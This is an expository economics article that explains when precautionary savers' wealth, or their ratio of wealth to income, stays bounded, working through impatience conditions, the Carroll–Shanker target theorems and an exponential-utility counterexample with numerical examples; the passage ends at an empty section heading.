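# When precautionary savers accumulate wealth without bound: the impatience conditions

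## The saving problem and what "without bound" means

Precautionary saving is the extra saving people do because they are uncertain about their future income. If two households have the same average income, but one has a secure salary and the other has a real chance of losing its pay, the second has a reason to spend less today. In *Precautionary Saving and Precautionary Wealth*, Carroll and Kimball (2006) distinguish this saving from precautionary wealth, the stock it builds up over the years. If the risk never goes away, does the saver eventually have enough, or does wealth keep growing forever?

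Whether wealth grows without bound depends on impatience, the preference for spending now, which counters the incentive to save against uncertainty. In some versions of the problem these motives balance at a finite amount of wealth, and in others wealth grows without limit. The impatience conditions are the inequalities that separate these cases. They compare the saver's patience with the return on wealth and the growth of income. Economists need these conditions because, as Violante explains in *Consumption*, a model economy full of such savers may have no equilibrium if their wealth can grow without limit.

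### The saver's problem

Time runs in periods, say years. The saver starts a year with market resources m, meaning wealth plus that year's income, spends c, and keeps a = m − c. Each unit kept becomes R units a year later, when new income y′ arrives. With a prime for next year's values, the budget equation is

m′ = R(m − c) + y′.

If R is 1.04, a saver who has 150 and spends 100 carries 50 forward. That becomes 52, and with an income of 100 the saver starts the next year with 152. The return is known in advance, so only income is random.

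*Theoretical Foundations of Buffer Stock Saving* (Carroll and Shanker, 2025) splits income into a permanent part and a passing shock, which older models often do not. Permanent income p grows by a factor G on average, and each year a shock ψ with a mean of 1 raises or lowers it for good, as a promotion or a ruined career would. Next year's permanent income is therefore p′ = Gψ′p. Actual income is y′ = p′ξ′, where ξ is a passing shock, also with a mean of 1, such as a bonus or a few months without work. ξ can be zero, which happens with a probability of 0.005 a year in the main calibration. If G and ψ are always 1, income fluctuates around a fixed level.

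The saver chooses spending to make the expected value of

u(c₀) + βu(c₁) + β²u(c₂) + …

as large as possible. Here u is the utility from one year's spending and β is the discount factor. With β = 0.96, utility a year away counts for 96 percent of the same utility now, and utility fifty years away for about 13 percent.

The sum has no last term, so the saver lives forever. Carroll and Shanker treat this infinite life as a limit. They solve the problem for a saver with a known last period, move that period later and later, and check whether the spending rule converges. In the simulations in Carroll's *A Theory of the Consumption Function, With and Without Liquidity Constraints* (2001), the rule ten years before the end of life is already very close to the limiting one, though with a realistic income path that includes retirement, the resemblance lasts only until about age 50. Claims about unbounded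 wealth apply only to the limit, because a finite life with finite income can produce only finite wealth.

The utility function that most of this literature uses has constant relative risk aversion:

u(c) = c^(1−γ) / (1 − γ),

with the logarithm of c taking its place when γ is 1. The number γ is the curvature. It fixes how fast the value of an extra unit of spending falls as spending rises, because marginal utility, the utility of one more unit, is c^(−γ). With γ = 2, someone who doubles their spending values the next unit a quarter as much. Carroll gives a feel for the size: at γ = 2 a person is indifferent between $66,666 for certain and an even chance of $50,000 or $100,000, a gamble worth $75,000 on average. "Relative" means that attitudes to a gamble over a given percentage of spending are the same for rich and poor.

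Curvature in this function also determines how willing the saver is to shift spending from one year to another, and its inverse, 1/γ, measures that willingness. Carroll and Kimball note that more general preferences separate the two roles, but the standard conditions use one number for both.

### The Euler equation and the absolute patience factor

Suppose the saver sets aside one more unit today. The cost is u′(c), where the prime on u marks marginal utility. The unit becomes R units next year, each worth u′(c′) when it arrives, and the saver discounts that by β and averages over the incomes that might occur. If the gain were larger than the cost, the saver should save more; if it were smaller, less. At the best plan the two are equal:

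u′(c) = βR E[u′(c′)].

Economists call this the Euler equation. It can fail only when the saver has hit a borrowing limit, and only in one direction. The left side may then be larger than the right, because the saver would like to spend more today but cannot borrow the money.

Now take the risk away. Next year's spending is known, so the expectation drops out, and the utility function above turns the equation into c^(−γ) = βR(c′)^(−γ). Rearranging gives (c′/c)^γ = βR, and so

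c′/c = (βR)^(1/γ) = Þ.

Carroll and Shanker call Þ (the old letter thorn) the absolute patience factor. Spending would grow by this factor each year if the saver faced no risk and no borrowing limit. When Þ is below 1, the saver has absolute impatience. Johns Hopkins University's *Consumption Under Perfect Foresight and CRRA Utility* describes such a person as deliberately spending so much now that spending will have to fall later.

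For the common values R = 1.04, β = 0.96 and γ = 2, βR is 0.9984 and its square root, Þ, is about 0.999. This saver is very mildly impatient. Without risk, their spending would shrink by 0.08 percent a year and be about 8 percent lower after a century. If β rises to 0.97, Þ becomes about 1.004, and spending would instead be some 55 percent higher after a century. Whether Þ is above or below 1 depends on βR alone. A higher curvature γ only moves Þ closer to 1 from either side; at γ = 5, the first saver's Þ is 0.9997.

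Conditions for a world with income risk can use Þ, a number from the riskless case, because whether wealth can grow without bound depends on what savers do when they are already very rich. With income risk, expected spending growth is above Þ, but Carroll and Shanker show that it approaches Þ as market resources become very large.

### Prudence and why the motive fades

Risk enters the Euler equation through the average of next year's marginal utility. If γ = 2 and next year's spending is certain to be 1, marginal utility is 1. If spending is instead equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, its average is still 1, but marginal utility is 4 in the bad case and 0.44 in the good one, which averages 2.22. An extra unit carried into next year is then more than twice as valuable. To restore equality, the saver has to spend less today and carry more forward, and this extra saving is called precautionary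 saving.

The result depends on marginal utility being convex. It climbs steeply as spending approaches zero and flattens out as spending rises, so the bad case adds more to the average than the good case takes away. If utility were quadratic, marginal utility would be a straight line and the two cases would cancel. The same risk would then not change saving, although the saver would still dislike it. Kimball (1989), in *Precautionary Saving in the Small and in the Large*, named this convexity prudence. Prudence is how strongly a person prepares for uncertainty, as distinct from risk aversion, which is how much they dislike it.

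Kimball also measured it, using absolute prudence, −u‴/u″, which equals (γ + 1)/c for the utility function above. A small risk to next year's income affects saving about as much as a sure loss equal to half the risk's variance times absolute prudence. Suppose γ = 2 and the income risk has a standard deviation of 20. For a saver who expects to spend 100 next year, the equivalent loss is ½ × 400 × 3/100 = 6, or 6 percent of spending. For a saver who expects to spend 1,000, the same risk is equivalent to a loss of 0.6, or 0.06 percent of spending, so the richer saver hardly needs to react to it.

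So the precautionary motive fades as wealth rises. Carroll explains that an extra unit of resources makes the saver better able to absorb a bad year, which leaves less reason to hold spending down. Prudence alone does not guarantee this, because with exponential utility, where absolute prudence is constant, Violante notes that uninsurable income risk lowers spending by the same amount at every level of wealth. The kind of risk also matters, because an uncertain return puts more money at stake as wealth grows, while salary risk does not.

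The precautionary motive fades as wealth grows, but impatience, though weak, stays steady. If Þ is below 1 and income has no upward trend, impatience therefore outweighs precaution at some level of wealth. In outline, this is the proof that wealth stays bounded.

### Borrowing limits

A saver may also face a borrowing limit, and the literature uses two kinds. The modeller imposes the first directly, for instance a ≥ 0, which rules out all debt even when the saver could certainly repay. Such a limit produces precautionary saving even without prudence, as Violante shows with quadratic utility. Riskier income makes the saver more likely to hit the limit next year and have to cut spending sharply, so the saver holds more wealth now.

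The second is the natural borrowing limit, the most a person could owe and still be sure of repaying out of the worst possible income. If the lowest possible income is y_min, the limit is y_min/(R − 1). With y_min at 10 a year and R = 1.04, the limit is 250. A person who owes 250 this year owes 260 next year. If income is then 10, they can pay 10 and roll over the remaining 250, but they have nothing left to spend. When γ is 1 or more, spending nothing has a utility of minus infinity, so an optimising saver avoids even a small risk of it. Debt therefore always stays below the natural limit, and the Euler equation holds exactly.

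In Carroll and Shanker's model the worst possible income is zero, so the natural borrowing limit is also zero. Savers are free to borrow but never do, and they never spend everything they have. As the probability of a zero-income year approaches zero, their behaviour converges on that of a saver who is banned from borrowing. The choice between a natural and an imposed limit is secondary for the question of unbounded wealth, because both set a lower bound on wealth but no upper bound.

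### Four meanings of "unbounded"

Authors use "unbounded" and "without bound" for at least four different claims. In the table, a is the wealth left after spending and m/p is the ratio of market resources to permanent income.

| Claim | In symbols | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| The level of wealth goes to infinity | a → ∞ with probability 1 | Falling back below some fixed sum again and again |
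| The ratio of wealth to income goes to infinity | m/p → ∞ with probability 1 | Wealth that merely keeps pace with income |
| The expected ratio rises from every level | E[m′/p′] > m/p for every m/p | A target ratio |
| A stable distribution has no upper limit | For every x, the chance of exceeding x settles at a positive number | A ceiling that wealth never crosses |

If permanent income grows, wealth can grow without bound while its ratio to permanent income stays constant. If that ratio is a positive constant k, and permanent income starts at p₀ and grows by a factor of G each year, wealth after t years is k × p₀ × G^t. When G is above 1, this eventually exceeds any fixed level.

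Carroll simulates savers with realistic values, using the β, R and γ above and income growth of 3 percent a year. On average they hold wealth of 0.43 times annual permanent income, or about five months' worth. With permanent income of $50,000, that is $21,500. A century later, permanent income is about $961,000 and average wealth is about $413,000. The ratio is still 0.43, and both amounts keep growing at 3 percent a year. These savers are absolutely impatient, since their Þ is 0.999. Absolute impatience therefore does not limit the level of wealth when income keeps growing, because savers need a bigger cushion for a bigger income.

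The ratio of wealth to permanent income can also grow without bound while wealth itself does not. If a person's wealth stays at $100,000 while their permanent income shrinks by 1 percent a year, the ratio goes to infinity.

The third claim is about an expectation one year ahead, and it is easy to mistake for the second. Carroll and Shanker say "without bound" even though the condition they state concerns the expected ratio. When a permanent shock halves a person's income, the ratio of existing wealth to permanent income doubles, and a few such jumps can raise the average even if the ratio falls in most years. Carroll and Shanker construct a case by quadrupling the variance of permanent shocks in their main calibration, which raises the standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.2 and eliminates the target ratio. If the shocks are lognormal, a very wealthy saver's expected ratio then rises by about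 1 percent a year, while the median change is a fall of about 1 percent. These values also satisfy the economist Adam Szeidl's condition for the ratio to have a stable distribution across savers, so the third claim can hold while the second fails.

The fourth claim is the weakest, and it is incompatible with the first when both are about the level of wealth. If wealth has a stable distribution with no upper limit, a saver who lives long enough will at some time hold more than any given sum, but wealth will later fall back below it. The share of time spent above the sum is fixed, and it is small when the sum is large. If wealth diverges instead, it eventually rises above any given sum and stays there.

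## Absolute impatience: when the level of wealth stays bounded

If income does not grow over time, absolute impatience is usually enough to put a ceiling on the level of wealth. Schechtman and Escudero (1977), in *Some results on "an income fluctuation problem"*, proved an early version of this result, and economists still use their name for the saver's problem. Their consumer cannot borrow, earns a known return and receives a random income each year. They assume that

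- βR is below 1;
- each year's income is independent of earlier years' and lies between a lowest value y_min and a highest value y_max;
- as spending c grows, −log u′(c)/log c approaches a finite number.

Resources then never pass some finite ceiling, however lucky the saver is and however long they live.

The condition on utility concerns only very high spending. With constant relative risk aversion, marginal utility is c^(−γ), so the ratio is γ at every level of spending and the condition holds. Stachurski and Toda (2018) explain in *An Impossibility Theorem for Wealth in Heterogeneous-agent Models with Limited Heterogeneity* that, for smooth utility functions, the condition amounts to requiring that relative risk aversion, −cu″/u′, converge to a constant as spending rises, though it can vary at low spending.

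### Why resources fall even after the best income

Violante gives an informal version of the proof, which compares the saver's resources this year, m, with their resources next year if they receive the highest possible income, y_max. Next year's resources are then m⁺ = R(m − c(m)) + y_max, where c(m) is what the saver spends this year. If m⁺ is below m, resources fall whatever income the saver receives. The task is to show that this happens whenever m is large enough.

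Next year's best and worst possible incomes differ by y_max − y_min, whether the saver is rich or poor. Spending differs by no more than that, because a saver spends at most one extra unit for each extra unit of resources. Total spending rises without limit as the saver gets richer, so this difference becomes small relative to total spending. If income ranges from 50 to 150, a saver who spends about 10,000 a year will spend at most 1 percent more after the best income than after the worst. With γ = 2, marginal utility then differs by at most about 2 percent.

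Now write q for the ratio of expected marginal utility next year to marginal utility after the best income:

q(m) = E[u′(c(m′))] / u′(c(m⁺)).

The ratio is at least 1, since an extra unit is worth least after the best income, and it measures how much income risk matters to this saver. The previous paragraph shows that q approaches 1 as m grows. With q in it, the Euler equation becomes

u′(c(m)) = βR × q(m) × u′(c(m⁺)).

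Since βR is fixed below 1 and q approaches 1, their product is below 1 at all resources above some level. Above that level, u′(c(m)) is smaller than u′(c(m⁺)). Lower marginal utility means higher spending, so the saver spends more this year than they will next year, even if they receive the best possible income. Spending rises with resources, so m is larger than m⁺.

The argument also holds with a borrowing limit. A saver at the limit carries nothing forward, so next year's resources are at most y_max, which is below m for a rich saver. The ceiling is the highest level at which resources do not fall when income is y_max. A saver who starts below the ceiling never exceeds it, even with an income of y_max every year, and resources above the ceiling fall every year.

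The ceiling can be very high. Take β = 0.96, R = 1.04 and γ = 2, with income between 50 and 150 and an average of 100. At high wealth the precautionary motive is negligible, and the saver's total wealth, meaning resources plus the present value of future income, is multiplied by Þ = 0.9992 each year, apart from income surprises. The best surprise adds 50, so the 0.08 percent decline outweighs it only when total wealth is above about 62,500. Future income accounts for 2,500 of that, which leaves a ceiling on resources of about 60,000, or 600 years of average income. A saver who started with nothing and drew the best income every year would need roughly 800 years to get halfway. If β is 0.95, the ceiling drops to about 58 years of income. It is this sensitive to β because calculating it involves dividing by 1 − Þ, which is tiny when the saver is only just impatient.

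Most savers stay far below the upper bound on wealth because they draw down their savings in bad years. Açıkgöz (2016), in *On the Existence and Uniqueness of Stationary Equilibrium in Bewley Economies*, proves that a saver in the lowest income state always runs down wealth if there is some chance of a better state next year. Income can then only stay the same or rise, so the saver has no need to save for a lower income.

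### Other incomes and other utility functions

Violante also credits the bounded-wealth result to Clarida (1987) and Huggett (1997). In earlier work, Huggett (1993) dealt with persistent income, where a good year makes another good year more likely. His saver has constant relative risk aversion and an income that switches between two levels.

Persistent income complicates the last step of the proof. When income is independent from year to year, spending depends only on resources, so lower spending next year implies lower resources. When income is persistent, the saver may also cut spending because a bad year has worsened the outlook, even if resources haven't fallen. Açıkgöz solves this problem for any income process that moves among a finite number of levels with fixed probabilities.

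The condition on utility has also become weaker. Violante's version of the proof approximates q at high wealth as

q ≈ 1 + A × (y_max − E[y′]) × MPC.

A is absolute risk aversion, −u″/u′, at next year's best-case spending. MPC is the marginal propensity to consume, the share of one extra unit of resources that the saver spends at once. The income term is fixed and the MPC is at most 1, so q approaches 1 whenever A falls to zero. Requiring A to fall to zero is weaker than requiring constant relative risk aversion. If A is 1/√c, where c is spending, relative risk aversion is √c, which grows without bound as spending rises. But A still falls to zero (it is 0.01 when c is 10,000), so the saver's wealth is still bounded. Stachurski and Toda credit the proof under this weaker condition to Rabault (2002), for independent income, and Açıkgöz uses a similar condition.

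If income itself has no upper limit, wealth cannot have one either, because a single enormous income would carry the saver past any proposed ceiling. Stachurski and Toda therefore prove something different. They assume that relative risk aversion stays below some finite number as spending rises, and show that a rich enough saver's resources satisfy

m′ ≤ ρm + y′, with ρ below 1.

When R is at least 1, ρ can be any number between Þ and 1, where the γ in Þ is the limiting upper bound on relative risk aversion at high spending. An income windfall of 1,000 then adds at most 1,000ρ to next year's resources, 1,000ρ² to those of the year after, and so on, until its effect has almost vanished. A very large income can make wealth very large for a while, but that wealth does not keep growing on its own.

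It follows that very large fortunes cannot be much more common than very large incomes. Economists measure how common such extremes are with the Pareto exponent. When the exponent is 2, doubling a threshold cuts the share of people above it to a quarter, and a smaller exponent means more people at the extreme. Stachurski and Toda prove that wealth in this model cannot have a smaller exponent than income. They cite estimates of about 1.5 for wealth and 2 to 3 for income, so the model fails to match the data. The model assumes constant patience, infinite lives and a riskless return, and under these assumptions savers do not accumulate enough to explain actual fortunes. Relaxing any of these assumptions can produce a more unequal distribution, and the best-known way is to make returns random.

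### Impatient savers whose wealth diverges

βR below 1 is not sufficient for every utility function. Schechtman and Escudero themselves give an example in which wealth may converge to infinity with probability 1. Chamberlain and Wilson (2000), in *Optimal Intertemporal Consumption under Uncertainty*, note that it has βR below 1 and income that is independent from year to year, so only the utility function can be at fault. Açıkgöz cites the example when explaining that exponential utility, combined with enough income risk, makes an impatient saver's wealth explode.

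Exponential utility, u(c) = −(1/α)e^(−αc), has marginal utility e^(−αc). Its absolute risk aversion is α at every level of spending, so it never falls to zero. The ratio of marginal utilities in two cases depends on the difference in spending between them, measured in money. The proof fails for this utility function because q stays above 1 by the same amount however rich the saver becomes.

This case has an explicit solution when the saver is free to borrow. Suppose income is normally distributed with a standard deviation of σ, and guess that spending is a straight line in resources, c = κm + b. An income surprise of one unit then changes next year's spending by κ, so spending has a standard deviation of κσ. For a normal variable, the average of e^(−αc′) is e^(−αE[c′] + α²κ²σ²/2). Putting this into the Euler equation and taking logarithms gives

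E[c′] − c = (1/α) log(βR) + ακ²σ²/2.

The right side is the same at every level of resources, so the left side must be too. The budget equation allows this only if κ = (R − 1)/R, which means the saver spends the interest earned by an extra unit of resources and keeps the unit itself.

The log(βR) term on the right side is the effect of impatience, which is negative when βR is below 1. The other term is the effect of precaution, which is always positive. With R = 1.04, β = 0.96, α = 4, σ = 0.5 and average income equal to 1, κ is about 0.0385. Impatience contributes −0.0004 and precaution contributes +0.00074, so expected spending rises by about 0.0003 a year. Resources rise by 1/κ times as much, about 0.009 a year on average, even though βR is 0.9984, which is below 1.

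Because κ = (R − 1)/R, next year's resources equal this year's plus 0.009 plus the income surprise. Resources therefore follow a random walk with upward drift and go to infinity with probability 1, but very slowly. After a century, the drift has added less than one year's income, while the income surprises have produced a standard deviation across savers of five years' income. The total drift takes about 3,200 years to equal the standard deviation, which also grows over time.

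Caballero (1990) derives the same formula differently in *Consumption Puzzles and Precautionary Savings*. He first assumes that the saver's discount rate, δ = 1/β − 1, equals the interest rate, r = R − 1. Expected spending then grows by (1/α) log E[e^(−αv)], where v is the surprise in next year's spending. With independent income, v is κ times the income surprise, and if that surprise is normal, the growth is ακ²σ²/2. When the two rates differ, Caballero adds (r − δ)/α. At these values, this term is −0.00042, compared with −0.00040 using the exact logarithm, and total expected growth is still +0.0003.

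His formula also covers more persistent shocks. If every income surprise were permanent, the saver would adjust spending by the full amount of the surprise instead of κ times that amount, and the precautionary term would be 676 times as large.

An exponential saver can still be impatient enough for wealth to drift down. With the other values unchanged, this happens when β is below about 0.9587. It also happens at β = 0.96 if σ is below about 0.37. In general, impatience has to satisfy

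βR < e^(−α²κ²σ²/2),

a threshold that becomes stricter as income gets riskier. In his lecture notes, Angeletos (2004), in *Self Insurance and Risk Taking*, contrasts the two kinds of preferences. With exponential utility, only one interest rate below the discount rate keeps expected wealth steady. With risk aversion that diminishes as in the standard utility function, every rate below the discount rate gives finite wealth. Even at that single rate, the exponential saver's own wealth has no ceiling, since a random walk without drift eventually passes any level.

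Angeletos also gives an approximation for constant relative risk aversion, which replaces α with γ/c. The table uses this approximation to compare savers who face the same income risk. It shows their expected change in spending over a year, in units of average income, with κ held at 0.0385.

| Current spending | Exponential utility, α = 4 | Constant relative risk aversion, γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.0003 | +0.0003 |
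| 2 | +0.0003 | −0.0004 |
| 10 | +0.0003 | −0.0039 |

Both savers have a relative risk aversion of 4 at a spending level of 1. Above that level, impatience soon outweighs the precautionary motive for the saver with constant relative risk aversion, but it never does for the exponential saver, whose relative risk aversion is αc and so reaches 400 at a spending level of 100.

For wealth to stay bounded, absolute risk aversion has to approach zero as consumption rises. Violante summarises the requirement as decreasing absolute risk aversion, but a decrease alone is not enough. If marginal utility is c^(−γ)e^(−αc), absolute risk aversion is α + γ/c, which keeps falling as c rises but never goes below α. A very rich saver with these preferences therefore behaves almost exactly like the saver with exponential utility.

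### How far to trust the exponential example

Economists use exponential utility mainly because they can solve models with it by hand, but it has some bad properties. Caballero concedes that spending can become negative. In the example above, spending is negative once resources fall below about −25, and a saver who starts with resources of 1 has roughly a 16 percent chance of ever falling that low. Aviv (2011), in *Exponential Utility with Non-Negative Consumption*, solves a version that requires spending to be non-negative, and complains that the literature often omits this constraint and so arrives at economically unviable solutions. Normal shocks are also unbounded, so income itself can be negative. With a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, this happens in about one year out of 44. Schechtman and Escudero's theorem assumes bounded income, so the example as it stands violates that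 assumption as well as the condition on utility.

Neither problem causes the divergence. If a coin toss that sets income at 0.5 or 1.5 replaces the normal shock, income is positive and bounded, the standard deviation is still 0.5, and Caballero's formula gives a drift that differs from the old one only in the seventh decimal place. If the saver also cannot borrow, spending is always positive, because the saver has at least this year's income to spend. At any given level of resources, a saver who cannot borrow spends no more than one who can, so their wealth grows at least as fast and still goes to infinity. With both changes, every assumption of the theorem holds except the one about utility.

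The preferences are the least believable part of the example. Caballero points out that an exponential investor would put the same sum into risky assets however rich they became, and Angeletos calls it disturbing that risk aversion does not depend on wealth. The example shows that the theorem fails without its condition on utility, but it gives little reason to expect impatient people to accumulate without limit.

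### The same saver without risk

When future income is certain, q equals 1 at every level of wealth. The condition on utility is then unnecessary, and βR below 1 bounds wealth even with exponential utility. Roulleau-Pasdeloup (2025), in *Explicit Consumption Functions with Borrowing Constraints*, describes an impatient saver who has constant income and cannot borrow. They spend more than their income until their wealth runs out, which takes a finite time, and then spend exactly what they earn. This is slow when impatience is mild. With β = 0.96, R = 1.04 and γ = 2, his formula implies that someone who starts with ten years' income saved takes about 440 years to spend it.

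Without risk, wealth also stays bounded when βR is 1. The saver wants spending to be the same every year. With a constant income, they spend that income and the interest on their wealth, so their wealth never changes. If income varies on a known schedule, they save only to keep spending even. Suppose R is 1.04, β is 1/1.04, and income alternates between 150 and 50, starting with 150. The saver spends about 101 every year. They save 49 in each good year, which grows to 51, and spend it all in the next bad year. Chamberlain and Wilson prove that whenever income is certain and βR is 1, spending never falls and converges to a limit, which is generally finite. If a coin toss decided each year whether income was 150 or 50, the same saver's wealth would go to infinity.

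## Growth impatience: when the ratio of wealth to income has a finite target

Schechtman and Escudero's ceiling on wealth depends on income staying between fixed limits. To determine whether wealth stays in proportion to income that keeps growing, Carroll and Shanker compare Þ, the factor by which desired spending grows, with G, the factor by which permanent income grows. The saver has growth impatience when Þ is below G.

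A saver with growth impatience saves only because of risk. Suppose someone has no wealth and knows for certain that their income will rise from 100 this year to 103 next year. With β = 0.96, R = 1.04 and γ = 2, a unit saved becomes 1.04 units, but the saver discounts next year, and an extra unit matters less to someone who is spending 103. The saved unit is therefore worth βR/G^γ = 0.9984/1.0609, or about 0.94, of a unit spent now, so this person would rather borrow than save. Carroll and Shanker show that if such a person cannot borrow and starts with some wealth, they run it down to zero in a finite time and then spend exactly what they earn. With risk, the same person keeps some wealth as protection, which economists call a buffer stock.

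### Dividing everything by permanent income

In Carroll and Shanker's model, next year's income is Gψ′pξ′, where p is permanent income and the permanent shock ψ′ and the passing shock ξ′ both average 1. With constant relative risk aversion, the fraction of resources m that the saver spends depends only on the ratio of m to p. If m and p both double, every spending plan the saver could afford also doubles, and doubling all the plans does not change which one is best, so the saver spends twice as much.

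Write z for the ratio m/p and s for the ratio of spending to permanent income, c/p. Dividing the budget equation by next year's permanent income gives

z′ = R(z − s)/(Gψ′) + ξ′.

Suppose a saver with permanent income of 100 has 150 and spends 100. The remaining 50 grows to 52. Without a permanent shock, permanent income rises to 103, and the ratio of this wealth to permanent income is 0.505. A shock of ψ′ = 0.5 cuts permanent income to 51.5, making the ratio 1.01. If ψ′ is 1.5, the ratio is 0.337. When the two shocks are equally likely, the average ratio is 0.673, a third higher than without a shock, even though the saver has 52 in every case and permanent income still grows by 3 percent on average.

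The increase comes from dividing by ψ, which is random. When ψ averages 1, the average of 1/ψ is above 1, because a fall in income raises the ratio by more than an equal rise lowers it. Here 1/ψ is either 2 or 0.667, and the average is 1.333. The two conditions in Carroll and Shanker's theorems differ only by E[1/ψ], the average of 1/ψ.

### How the ratio changes at very high wealth

The ratio of wealth to income has a finite target if savers with a very high ratio expect it to fall, so it is enough to know how very rich savers behave.

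Without risk, spending grows by Þ each year, so a plan that starts at c has a present value of

c(1 + Þ/R + (Þ/R)² + …) = c/(1 − Þ/R),

provided Þ is below R. The saver can afford the plan whose present value equals their total wealth, so they spend a share 1 − Þ/R of it each year. At the values above this is 3.9 percent. Carroll and Shanker prove that a saver with risky income spends the same share of resources in the limit, because future income pays for a vanishing part of a very rich person's spending.

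A very rich saver therefore keeps a share Þ/R of their resources. The return multiplies this by R, so resources change by a factor of Þ. Permanent income changes by a factor of Gψ′, and dividing one by the other gives

z′/z → Þ/(Gψ′), and on average E[z′/z] → Þ E[1/ψ]/G.

Strong growth impatience means that this last expression is below 1. When it holds, a rich enough saver expects the ratio to fall.

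### The two theorems

In their first theorem on targets, Carroll and Shanker show that strong growth impatience gives each saver exactly one target ratio. The saver expects the ratio to rise when it is below the target and to fall when it is above. They assume that γ is above 1 and that the shocks have upper and lower bounds. They also assume finite value of autarky and weak return impatience, two conditions that ensure a best plan exists.

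When z is close to zero, next year's income alone makes E[z′] many times larger than z. When z is very large, strong growth impatience makes E[z′] smaller than z. Since E[z′]/z changes continuously between these extremes, it must equal 1 at some value of z.

It remains to show that this happens only once. An extra unit of z raises E[z′] by R E[1/ψ]/G times the part of the unit that the saver keeps. Savers spend a smaller part of an extra unit as they get richer, but never less than 1 − Þ/R, so they keep at most Þ/R. The extra unit then raises E[z′] by at most Þ E[1/ψ]/G, which is below 1. E[z′] − z therefore falls steadily as z rises and can cross zero only once. (If Þ is at least R, a very rich saver keeps nearly everything. R then takes the place of Þ in these limits, which makes them no larger, so the argument still works.)

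The second theorem needs only growth impatience, Þ/G below 1, along with the same existence conditions. It concerns the level of resources instead of the ratio. It says that there is one ratio, the "pseudo-target", at which the saver expects resources to grow by exactly G. Below it they expect resources to grow faster than that, and above it more slowly. The ratios for the two theorems solve nearly identical equations:

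- target: (R/G) × E[1/ψ] × (z − s) + 1 = z
- pseudo-target: (R/G) × (z − s) + 1 = z

If there are no permanent shocks, E[1/ψ] is 1 and the two ratios are the same. Otherwise the target is the higher of the two. A saver at the target therefore expects resources to grow a little more slowly than income, even though they expect the ratio to stay the same. Both can hold because the chance that income will fall raises the expected ratio.

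Each condition is sufficient for its result. If strong growth impatience fails, this directly implies only that a very rich saver does not expect the ratio to fall. A lower ratio might still act as a target, depending on the whole spending rule, which economists have to compute.

### The calibrated saver

Carroll and Shanker's main example uses income growth of 3 percent, a standard deviation of 0.1 for each of the two shocks and a 0.005 chance of zero income. These values come from Carroll's 1992 work, which used a long-running survey of American households. The other values, R = 1.04, β = 0.96 and γ = 2, are conventional.

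With these numbers, Þ is 0.999 and Þ/G is 0.970, so growth impatience holds. If the permanent shock ψ is lognormal with a mean of 1 and a log standard deviation of σ, then E[1/ψ] = e^(σ²). At σ = 0.1 this is 1.010, which raises the factor for strong growth impatience to 0.980. That is also below 1, so the saver has a target. Someone so rich that income no longer matters would expect their ratio to fall by 2 percent a year and to halve in about 34 years. The existence conditions also hold, because their factors, 0.941 and about 0.07, are both below 1.

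Strong growth impatience holds by a much wider margin here than absolute impatience, because Þ is only 0.08 percent below 1 but 3 percent below G. In the previous section, where income was constant, the saver's wealth had a ceiling of about 600 years' income because such weak impatience takes effect only at enormous wealth. When income grows by 3 percent, the same preferences limit the ratio of wealth to income far more effectively.

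In a 2023 version of *Theoretical Foundations of Buffer Stock Saving*, Carroll also uses targets of this kind to help explain why middle-class households cut their spending more than poor or rich ones did in the Great Recession. News of greater income risk should have little effect on the poor, who have hardly anything left to cut, or on the rich, whose spending does not depend much on their salaries. Middle-class households have a reason to rebuild their buffer and the means to do it.

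### Larger permanent shocks

In Carroll and Shanker's case with quadrupled variance, where σ is 0.2, growth impatience holds but strong growth impatience fails. E[1/ψ] becomes e^0.04, or 1.041, and Þ E[1/ψ]/G becomes 0.970 × 1.041 = 1.010. The spending rule they compute has no target, but the pseudo-target still exists because growth impatience does not depend on σ.

The target disappears because a more variable income has a higher average inverse, which raises the average ratio of wealth to income. Carroll and Shanker reject the explanation that riskier income makes people save more, because the precautionary motive is negligible at the very high ratios where the condition applies. A very rich saver keeps the same share of resources whether income is more or less risky.

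Even without a target, the ratio can settle into a stable distribution across savers. Adam Szeidl proved this in 2013. As Harmenberg (2021), in *Aggregating Heterogeneous-Agent Models with Permanent Income Shocks*, sets out the result, a stable distribution exists if

log(Þ/G) < E[log ψ],

and no such distribution exists if the inequality is reversed. The condition follows from looking at the logarithm of the ratio. For a very rich saver, log z changes each year by log(Þ/G) − log ψ′. These changes add up over time, so log z drifts down if their average is negative and up if it is positive. For a lognormal shock, E[log ψ] is −σ²/2. In the quadrupled case this is −0.020, while log(Þ/G) is −0.030, so the condition holds and log z drifts down by 0.010 a year.

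The expected ratio still rises by 1 percent a year, because a few very large ratios pull up the average. In a group of savers so rich that their income stays negligible for a century, the median ratio ends at about 36 percent of its starting value, and only 30 percent of the savers have a higher ratio than they began with. Yet the average ratio ends at 2.6 times its starting value, and the 5 percent of savers with the highest ratios account for nearly two-thirds of the sum of all the ratios.

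The wealth of everyone in the group, including these 5 percent, has been multiplied by Þ each year, so after a century each person has about 8 percent less than at the start. Their ratios differ only because their incomes do, and the ratios are highest for those whose permanent income has done worst.

A stable distribution can even have an infinite average. Ma, Stachurski and Toda (2020) give conditions under which wealth is stationary and still has a Pareto tail, in a general saving problem where returns and patience can vary. Carroll and Shanker point out that, apart from the chance of zero income, their model is a special case of that problem, with R/(Gψ) as the random return. For such a process the Pareto exponent is the positive number a that solves

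E[(Þ/(Gψ))^a] = 1.

At σ = 0.1 the exponent is about 5, so very high ratios are rare. At σ = 0.2 it is about 0.5. Doubling a high threshold then reduces the share of savers above it by only 30 percent, and the average ratio is infinite because the average is finite only when the exponent is above 1. With a set to 1, the left side of the equation is the factor for strong growth impatience. Therefore, if Szeidl's condition holds, the average is finite if and only if strong growth impatience holds.

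With still larger shocks Szeidl's condition fails too. The table uses the main calibration and changes only σ.

| σ | Growth impatience: Þ/G below 1 | Strong growth impatience: Þ E[1/ψ]/G below 1 | Szeidl's condition: log(Þ/G) − E[log ψ] below 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.970, holds | 0.980, holds | −0.025, holds |
| 0.20 | 0.970, holds | 1.010, fails | −0.010, holds |
| 0.25 | 0.970, holds | 1.033, fails | +0.001, fails |

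At σ = 0.25, the ratio of a typical rich saver drifts upwards, and no stable distribution of ratios exists.

All of this depends on income shocks being permanent. If they eventually faded, their effect on the ratio would too, and over long periods a rich saver's ratio would change by a factor of Þ/G a year whatever the value of σ. Carroll and Shanker cite studies of administrative data in which the year-to-year correlation of the lasting part of income is between 0.98 and 1. At 0.98, about two-thirds of a shock would remain after 20 years and 13 percent after a century. The data support treating shocks as permanent over a working life, but they are weaker evidence for the very long run, where these conditions differ.

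### Total wealth across a population

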